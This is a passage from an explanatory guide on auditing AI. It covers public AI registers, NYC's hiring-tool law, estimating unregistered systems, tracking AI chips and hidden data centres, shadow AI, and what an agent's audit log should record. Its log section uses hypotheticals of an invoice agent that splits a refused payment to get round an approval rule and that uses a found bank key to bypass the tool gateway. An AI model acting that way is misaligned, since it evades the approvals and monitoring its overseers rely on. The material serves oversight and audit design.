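New York City's register of its agencies' AI tools has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors examined how the city governs AI, including its reliance on agencies to report the tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. A record number doesn't show that the register is complete, because agencies could be adopting tools faster than they report them.

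Dutch public bodies publish entries in a national algorithm register. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the register. Most of the omissions were probably not violations, since publication was not yet a legal duty. The organisations may also have failed to report some systems to the auditors, so the true share in the register may have been even lower.

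US federal agencies publish inventories of AI "use cases". One model used for five purposes can produce five entries, so the total is not a count of systems. The inventories leave out intelligence agencies. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. These findings are three years old and are no substitute for an audit of the current inventory, but they show that a legal duty to report was not enough to produce accurate entries.

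China's filing system covers services offered to the public. Companies must file recommendation algorithms and generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of filings. These generative services also need a security assessment, so an entry for one is better evidence than a declaration alone. Companies do not have to file models they use only internally, so the lists cannot show how many models Chinese companies run.

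New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides for registration of large AI developers. An investigator could use a list of developers to decide whom to question, but even a complete list would not show which models each developer has built and which it has released.

### New York City's missing hiring notices

If the union's company were hiring in New York City, the union could also check the company's website for a bias audit. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. There is no central register of these audits, so the public record is spread across employers' own websites.

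For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%), but could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test, and an applicant cannot see how much weight a recruiter gave a score. An employer may therefore have posted nothing because it has no tool, because it gives the tool's score little weight, or because it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

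The arithmetic shows how little the low rate settles. Let *q* be the share of the 391 employers whom the law covered, and *c* the share of those who posted an audit. If employers outside the law posted nothing, the study measured only the product:

*q* × *c* = 18 / 391 ≈ 4.6%.

If the law covered all 391 employers, only 4.6% of them complied, but if it covered 20, then 90% did. Nothing on the employers' websites shows how many used a covered tool, so someone would have to get that number from vendors' customer lists, procurement files or inspections.

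The published audits are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Nearly all those that Wright and colleagues found had impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with its rate for the group it selects most often, and a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped using the tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and found 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. They reported extensive difficulties in locating them, which suggests that a reader can also miss audits that exist.

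Employers that stayed silent risked only small fines, which Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) gives as $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. The chance of having to pay also seems to have been small. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Among 32 companies, the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised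 inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints.

According to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, and applicants in those cases are often unaware that a tool has screened them. This makes complaints a weaker check on the register, since people rarely complain about a tool they don't know was used. The city's low count of violations was therefore not good evidence of compliance. The Comptroller's figure does not give a citywide rate of violations either, because the 17 instances were only potential violations and the 32 companies may not be typical of New York employers.

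### Estimating how much is missing

A second list of AI systems, made independently of the register, can help estimate roughly how many systems the register leaves out. The method comes from biology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose an invented city has 120 AI systems in its public register. An auditor goes through the city's procurement records without consulting the register and lists 80 AI systems. When she compares the lists, she finds 32 systems in both. The register therefore contains 32 of her 80 systems, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all the city's systems, its 120 entries are 40% of the total, which must be 300. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of matches, the simple estimate is

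*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 120 × 80 / 32 = 300.

This formula tends to come out too high when there are few matches, and it fails altogether when there are none. The Chapman estimate corrects for that:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 121 × 81 / 33 − 1 = 296.

Both give a coverage of about 40% for the register. Together, the lists contain 120 + 80 − 32 = 168 different systems, so roughly 130 more would be in neither. The auditor should also give a range, because chance affects the number of matches. The usual variance formula for the Chapman estimate gives a standard error of about 33 systems, and so a 95% range of about 230 to 362 systems in total. The register would then hold between a third and a half of them.

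That range allows only for chance. It assumes that being on one list doesn't affect how likely a system is to be on the other, which is doubtful for AI systems. A large, well-known system tends to have both a big contract and a press officer who makes sure someone registers it. A small tool that one office bought with a credit card may have neither. Suppose the city really has 600 systems, 100 of them prominent and 500 obscure.

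| | Prominent | Obscure | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| In the register | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| In the procurement list | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| In both | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Simple estimate | 100 | 500 | 300 |

The auditor would see the same totals as before, 120, 80 and 32, and would again estimate 300 systems and 40% coverage, but the register actually holds only 20% of systems. The coverage estimate is too high because prominent systems account for 28 of the 32 matches.

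If she can sort the systems by prominence, perhaps by contract value, she can make a separate estimate for each group and add the results. In the example, this gives the correct total of 600. But the estimate for obscure systems depends on only four matches. One more would cut it from 500 to 400, so she would need a longer second list before relying on it. Sorting also helps only if she has found the characteristic that makes systems on one list more likely to appear on the other. A system that officials deliberately keep out of both the register and the procurement records will not show up in either group.

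Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If agencies mostly register tools they built themselves, and the auditor's list contains only tools they bought, there will be few matches. The estimate will also be too high if she misses matches, which can easily happen when the register uses an agency's project name and the contract uses the vendor's product name. If the true number of matches were 40 rather than 32, the simple estimate would fall from 300 to 240, and the register's estimated coverage would rise to 50%.

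If the register covers 40% of the systems in the procurement list, some of the other 60% may not have been legally required to be there. Suppose 20 of the 80 systems in the list fell outside the registration rules, and none of the 20 was in the register. The auditor should exclude them before she estimates compliance, which leaves 32 registered systems out of 60, or 53%.

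## Finding AI infrastructure that is not registered or monitored

A register lists only what people declare, but undeclared AI hardware still leaves traces. Somebody sold the chips, and the building that houses them draws power and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Inside a company, the traces are smaller, perhaps a subscription on an expense claim or a connection in a firewall log.

### What a state can see

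| Record | What it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | First buyer, type of chip, quantity, date | Resale, present location, use |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents computing power | Whether the customer is acting for someone else, and what it runs |
| Data-centre reports, such as permits and company statements | Site, buildings, planned power | Which chips are inside, and who uses them |
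| Training-compute reports | Operations used to train a model | Training that the developer did not report |

Sales records probably cover the most hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner.

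A chip register can also list where each chip is, but it would not show whether 10,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. A register of locations would not have revealed a problem, because the chips never left Malaysia, though a check on the customer might have.

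Rented computing is too large to ignore. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Most of that is domestic companies' computing power and capacity that Chinese users access through the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that a US bill to restrict this remote access passed the House in January 2026 and stalled in the Senate. But the export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved to close this gap in November. The effectiveness of any such rule depends on how well cloud companies know their customers.

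### From chips to a training run

If an investigator knows how many chips someone has, she can calculate how long they would need to reach the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ operations:

time = operations / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. For 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation,

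10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The answer depends on the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would need only 15 days.

Owning enough chips to train a large model does not show that the owner trained one. The owner may, for example, use them for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference also keeps chips busy and draws power, so a high electricity bill does not distinguish it from training.

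An owner can also split the work across ten sites with 1,000 chips each, which have the same capacity as one site with 10,000 but are each much harder to notice. The sites would have to exchange results over slower connections, which would probably lower utilisation, but even at 20% utilisation the run would take only 58 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods that need less bandwidth will make thresholds harder to enforce.

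Copying an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, avoids most of the computation because someone else has already done the initial training. The copy may need only a little more training to gain a new ability. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is intended to cover this case. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would prohibit further training that uses more than 10²³ operations and would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about three months. The proposal compares the power use of one H100 to that of an average American home, so the 16 chips would draw about as much power as 16 homes.

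### Monitoring training on known chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what large numbers of chips had been used to train. Firmware, the control software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector that the run had produced those weights. If the developer could not account for a snapshot, the inspector would have evidence of an undeclared run. How to produce such a proof was still an open technical problem.

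The snapshots exist only on participating chips, so Shavit added a third measure. It monitors the supply chain to stop anyone from stockpiling large numbers of untracked chips. He deliberately excluded consumer devices.

Later studies considered how to find chips outside such a system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for leads in infrared images, news reports and documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre components, then inspecting suspect sites. It also proposes verifying the design of a declared data centre, as nuclear inspectors do for nuclear plants, to make sure that it has no hidden room full of chips.

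Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind. They judged that authorities could keep control of known and newly made chips even if violations came to require less computing. The search for hidden chips would fail first, leaving authorities to monitor only what owners chose to show them.

### How small a data centre can an outsider find?

Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It estimates the power of the computing equipment from the number and size of the cooling units, then uses that power to estimate the number of chips. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. This test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same reference data.

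Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia and estimates its capacity at 170 megawatts (MW) and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Coloured streaks on the cooling fans in the satellite images indicated that the fans were turning. The images could not show the type of chip, which Epoch AI inferred from other evidence and which greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so an analyst who assumed that Horinger ran on H100s would have estimated about 130,000 of them, rather than the equivalent of 81,000. With its estimated capacity, the site could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 43 hours at 40% utilisation, but satellite images could not show whether it had done so.

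Construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, so nobody had hidden the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are better for checking claims about a known site than for finding an unknown one. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. In the United Arab Emirates, a developer announced that a data centre's steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished.

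Size matters most in finding unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as a facility shrinks. The times in the table below assume H100s at 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | What someone could see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 15 days | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small |
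| 1,000 | 1 MW | 5 months | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. The figure comes from one study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Larger sites can also be hard to identify. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips.

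These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal.

Electricity records are of limited use for finding unregistered AI infrastructure. A utility company would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more optimistic, because transmission lines are visible from space and inspectors can visit any site with unexplained power use. But they would need permission to enter, and the owner might generate the power on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low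 hundreds of megawatts, so secret generation on that scale may be possible.

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may belong to well-known companies with smaller sites. A site's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist, especially below 100 MW, where Epoch AI says it may miss many sites.

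### Chips that went missing

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up cases in which indictments or journalists described chips leaving legitimate supply chains, discounted allegations that might be false, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might sell, and corrected for chips that bypass those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

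The two results are close, but both depend on assumptions about smuggling that nobody has observed. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that 25% of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, but it offers little independent confirmation because Epoch AI took part of its market model from CNAS.

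Comparing two records of the same chips gives firmer leads. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap shows that some chips were unaccounted for, but it doesn't show that they went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

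Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese officials, because China does not prohibit the sale of these chips. The two customs services may also classify servers differently, so Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

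### Checking where a chip is

Sales records usually stop at the first buyer. In November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Location verification is meant to show where chips go after the sale.

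The leading proposal for verifying a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that responds within that time must be within 1,500 km of the server. A slow response proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay. No response could mean that the chip is in China, switched off or broken. The authorities also need to know which chips should respond, which is a good reason to combine the method with a central chip registry, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends.

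Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with satellite positioning, video inspections, inventory software and other methods. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only signal timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET recommends signal timing with a few inspections.

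That combination makes sense because someone could fake the signal. The chip identifies itself with a secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that a person with physical access might extract this key. Another machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

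A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to locate exported chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), the bill would accept inspections, location signals or sworn statements from companies, though a sworn statement still relies on the company's word. The semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially unworkable". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could comply.

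On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software reaches more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data. The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily. Nvidia has an interest in showing Congress that voluntary measures are enough.

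### AI tools that nobody approved

A company faces the same problem on a smaller scale when its employees use AI tools without permission, a practice security firms call *shadow AI*. Suppose a clerk at the company with the invoice agent pasted supplier contracts into a public chatbot in the first week of March. On 20 April, the auditor looks for traces of this in four places.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
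|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | AI programs and browser extensions on company computers | Chatbots on ordinary websites; AI functions added to approved software |
| Identity records | Sign-ins with a company account; outside tools with access to company mail or files | Accounts under a private email address |
| Expense records | Subscriptions and usage bills | Free services; tools that employees pay for themselves |
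| Outbound network logs | Which computer connected to an AI service, when, and often how much it sent | Traffic outside the company network; usually the text itself |

If a clerk used a free chatbot with a private account on a company laptop, only the network log is likely to show it, and that log may no longer exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue says that firewall records of connections to AI services are often the first evidence to disappear. She says some clients spent three days looking for logs before finding they had never stored them. LevelBlue sells incident response, so it benefits from such warnings, and its clients have already had an incident. Her account illustrates what can go wrong, but it does not show how common the problem is among companies in general.

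If the company keeps firewall logs for 30 days, they go back only to 21 March and no longer show the clerk's connections. The auditor should first ask the company to preserve the logs. She should also secure the clerk's laptop early, because continued use can overwrite any evidence left on it.

A private phone on a mobile network would leave no trace in any of the four records, unless the clerk claimed the cost. A model that runs on the laptop itself is easier to find. Once downloaded, an open-weight model can work without a connection, so daily traffic won't reveal it, but the auditor can look for the download, often several gigabytes in one day, and search company computers for large model files. For phones and home computers she can only ask people, who are more likely to answer honestly if the company promises not to punish them.

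### Stating what a search would have caught

The investigator should choose sources that fail for different reasons. Satellite images and electricity records both reveal a site by its size, so a small site can escape both. Sales records may reveal a small site if its owner bought the chips openly, but they can miss a large one if its owner bought them through a front company.

Suppose satellite images find 60% of sites of a certain size and sales records lead to 50%. If the two methods fail independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of sites, so together they find 80%. If the satellite images also find every site that the sales records reveal, the combination finds only 60%. The two-list estimate for public registers also assumes independence.

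She can then work through the search in this order:

1. Write down the operation she is looking for, with its size, duration and likely attempts at concealment.
2. For each source, write down how that operation could escape it, and how far back the records go.
3. Check whether one action, such as using a front company or a private phone, would defeat all the sources at once.
4. Test the search on known cases. A state can withhold the locations of some known data centres from its analysts, and a company can ask a colleague to use an unapproved tool for a day.
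5. Report the smallest operation that the search would probably have caught, and the conditions under which that holds.

A state that has searched its whole territory with satellite images and followed up every lead might conclude: "We would probably have found an undisguised site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. We could easily have missed 1,000 H100s in an ordinary commercial building, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months. We cannot rule out a much larger site if its owner was hiding it."

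The company's auditor might write, "We would probably have found any use of the chatbots on our list from an office computer since 21 March, but we would not have found earlier use with a free private account or any use on a private phone." Her search covers only tools the company doesn't know about. Finding messages that an approved agent hides in its ordinary traffic would require a different search.

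## Choosing what an AI agent's log records

A company that deploys an approved agent can decide beforehand what to record about it. It should start with the questions someone may ask later, because it usually can't recover information the log didn't capture. Nian and colleagues propose five properties a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The table applies them to the €7,400 payment.

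| Property | Question about the payment | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent pay, and to whom? | The full payment request and the reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened on the way to the payment? | Refused attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the payment comply with the €5,000 rule? | The amount, the rule in force and the approval |
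| Responsibility attribution | Who set the agent to work? | Every person and program in the chain of delegation |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the entry since? | A signature or hash chain |

It is easy to overlook the need to log every stage of an action, including requests that are refused. Suppose the agent requests the full €7,400, the payment service refuses because it finds no approval, and the agent then pays the supplier in two instalments of €3,700. A log of completed payments would contain two ordinary payments below the approval limit. If the log also contained the refused request, an auditor would suspect that the agent had split the payment to get round the rule.

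Any of the five properties can be missing while the other four are present. Nian and colleagues do not prove that the five are enough. They also give no figures for how complete a record must be, so the company has to set its own thresholds. Their framework leaves out rules that a machine cannot check, such as "no unreasonable payments".

### Five places to record

A company can't record everything in the table from a single place. It can record inside the agent, at a tool gateway (a program that passes the agent's calls on to its tools), in the operating system, on the network, or at the service that receives the request.

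| Observation point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Text the model read and wrote; attempted tool calls; abandoned plans | What a tool really did; anything the harness drops or misreports |
| Tool gateway | Every call that passes through, with its arguments, the reply and the policy decision | Calls that take another route; the model's reasoning |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Usually the content of encrypted traffic; actions on other machines |
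| Network | Addresses, times and volumes | Usually the content of encrypted traffic; actions within one machine |
| Receiving service | The request as it arrived, and its effect | What happened inside the company; attempts that never arrived |

Suppose the invoice agent can also run commands on its computer, and finds a saved key to the bank's payment interface in an old script. It runs the script and pays the supplier without going through the gateway, so the gateway records nothing. The harness records the command but not what the script did. If the company has turned on detailed operating system logging, that log will show that the script started, read the key and opened a connection. The network log will show encrypted traffic to the bank, but only the bank's records will show the amount and payee. An auditor could match these records by time, but first someone has to notice a payment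 on the bank statement that is missing from the gateway's log.

For payments, the company should probably treat the gateway's log as its main record and compare it regularly with the bank's. It still needs the harness's log for the text the model read. Operating-system and network logs are mainly useful for detecting activity that bypasses the gateway, and the company may not have operating-system logs if the agent runs on a vendor's computers.

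Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's system, the agent and the receiving service each to record their own part, and an independent service to store the records. In their view, an agent's records of itself can be useful but cannot alone prove to an outsider what happened. They acknowledge that their design does not help if the receiving service refuses to keep records, or if all the operators collude.

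Built-in audit logs can also have gaps. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file for a user without leaving the expected entry in the audit log.

A gateway can add so little delay that users would hardly notice it, although slowness is a common objection to gateways. Nian and colleagues tested their own gateway, Aegis, which can block a tool call or refer it to a person. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

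The false-alarm rate matters more than the delay. If an agent makes 20 tool calls per run and the errors are independent, about one run in five would contain a false alarm (1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21%). The rate could be higher in practice, because the harmless calls tested were simple ones such as database queries and file reads. The researchers selected the attacks themselves, so blocking all 48 is weak evidence of how Aegis would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

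The same paper offers weaker evidence that existing agents lack good records. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues treat these flaws as a sign of poor auditability, reasoning that an insecure system cannot produce trustworthy records. An attacker who exploited such a flaw might gain access to the log, but a tool that runs a harmful command can still record it accurately. The scan did not measure the logs themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they made all their measurements with their own tools, examined no commercial systems, and have not yet fully audited a deployed agent.

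### One complete record

Suppose the agent works for Jonas Weber, an accounts clerk, and uses his account in the company's payment service. If Keller had approved the €7,400 and the company had kept a complete record, the gateway's entry might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | pay-5512, 3 March, 11:24:07 UTC |
| Case | inv-2291, the same for every entry about this invoice |
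| Previous event | appr-0874 |
| Person represented | Jonas Weber, accounts clerk |
| Delegation | From Weber to invoice agent 3.2, running model version M-0211; supplier payments only; expires 31 March |
| Policy | Payment rules, version 14: Anna Keller approves payments above €5,000 |
| Approval | appr-0874 in the approval system: Anna Keller, 11:20:41, €7,400, this payee, this invoice |
| Inputs | Invoice, order and email, each with a fingerprint and a storage location |
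| Tool call | Create payment: €7,400, furniture supplier, account ending 4410, invoice 2291 |
| Result | Accepted by the bank, reference B-99103 |

The policy version lets the auditor look up the rule as it stood on 3 March, even if the company has since changed the limit. The fingerprints show whether the archived email is the one the agent received. The auditor should open the approval record in the approval system, because the gateway's copy might only repeat what the agent sent.

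The case number groups all the entries about one invoice, and the previous-event field puts them in order even if the computers' clocks are out of sync. But their order does not show what each step relied on. If a step relied on both the approval and a check of the supplier's account number, its entry should link to both.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want every system that handles a request to pass on such identifiers, along with who is acting and for whom. A web standard already passes on a trace identifier, but they would have to extend it to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. Their sample entry for an action is shorter than the one above, with no model version, policy version, inputs or result, though they present it only as an illustration.

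### The same payment without the delegation field

If the company removes the delegation field, the entry records only that Jonas Weber paid the furniture supplier €7,400 for invoice 2291 at 11:24, after Anna Keller had approved it. Every other field could be the same if Weber had made the payment by hand.

The record now fails the same-record test for who made the payment. If the account number was wrong, Weber may get the blame for the agent's mistake. He could also make a fraudulent payment himself and blame the agent. A search for the agent's March payments would miss this one. Nobody could rerun the case with the right model either, because the version number was in the missing field.

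The agent needs its own credentials, which must also show for whom it is acting. If it signs in with Weber's password, the payment service cannot tell the agent from Weber, and the company cannot fix that by adding a column to the log. In the agent guidance published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe recent research as moving in this direction. They cite the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, as arguing that agents should no longer act as if they were the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, so a receiving site can verify that they came from the agent.

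When agents delegate to other agents, the log needs to cover the whole chain of delegation. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she cannot cancel. Without a record of what each agent passed to the next, she cannot tell which of the three made the mistake or who owes her a refund.

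Many existing systems for checking permissions would lose this chain. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that they typically reduce it to one member, usually the most recent caller. They may then allow something that the chain as a whole does not permit. In Tallam's model, an agent's authority is the intersection of the unexpired permissions along the chain:

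authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ,

where C₁ is the set of actions open to the person at the start and Cₙ the set open to the agent that acts. Suppose Weber may pay suppliers but not change their bank details, while the agent's software can do both. When it acts for Weber, it may only pay. An auditor who sees only the agent's permissions would wrongly conclude that a change of bank details was allowed.

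The chain is hard to recover afterwards. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the right keys can work out which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, its attribution rate was only 22% to 24%, although other methods reached at most about 4%. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result would be of little use in an audit unless the measure is stricter than a simple choice between agents.

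### The legal minimum

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk purpose, so the Act probably doesn't require logging for the invoice agent, although bookkeeping law still applies to its payments. The logging rules would cover the software that ranks job applicants.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these logs: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. The Act does not specify which data to record for these purposes. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, the provider must determine this from the risk assessment and the system's intended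 purpose.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The logs need not include input data that led to no match, so an investigator may be unable to find out why a system failed to recognise someone.

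Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 gives providers a corresponding duty for the logs under their control.

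Someone the software rejected in January who learns about it in August may find that the employer lawfully deleted the log after six months. The employer also has to keep only the logs "under their control". If the vendor hosts the software, the employer may have none to keep, and the union would have to seek them from the vendor.

None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging requirement will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules. The Omnibus postponed Articles 19 and 26 along with this requirement. AI components of certain large EU-wide IT systems have until the end of 2030 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

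Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says ISO/IEC 24970 will describe common capabilities for logging events in AI systems, with requirements and an information model. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. A European draft, EN 18229-1, was still open for comments. VDE, a German standards and engineering association, explains that EN 18229-1 refers to the ISO/IEC text and is the one intended for harmonisation under the AI Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard can presume they comply with the requirements it covers, so a provider should check the status of EN 18229-1 as well as the international standard.

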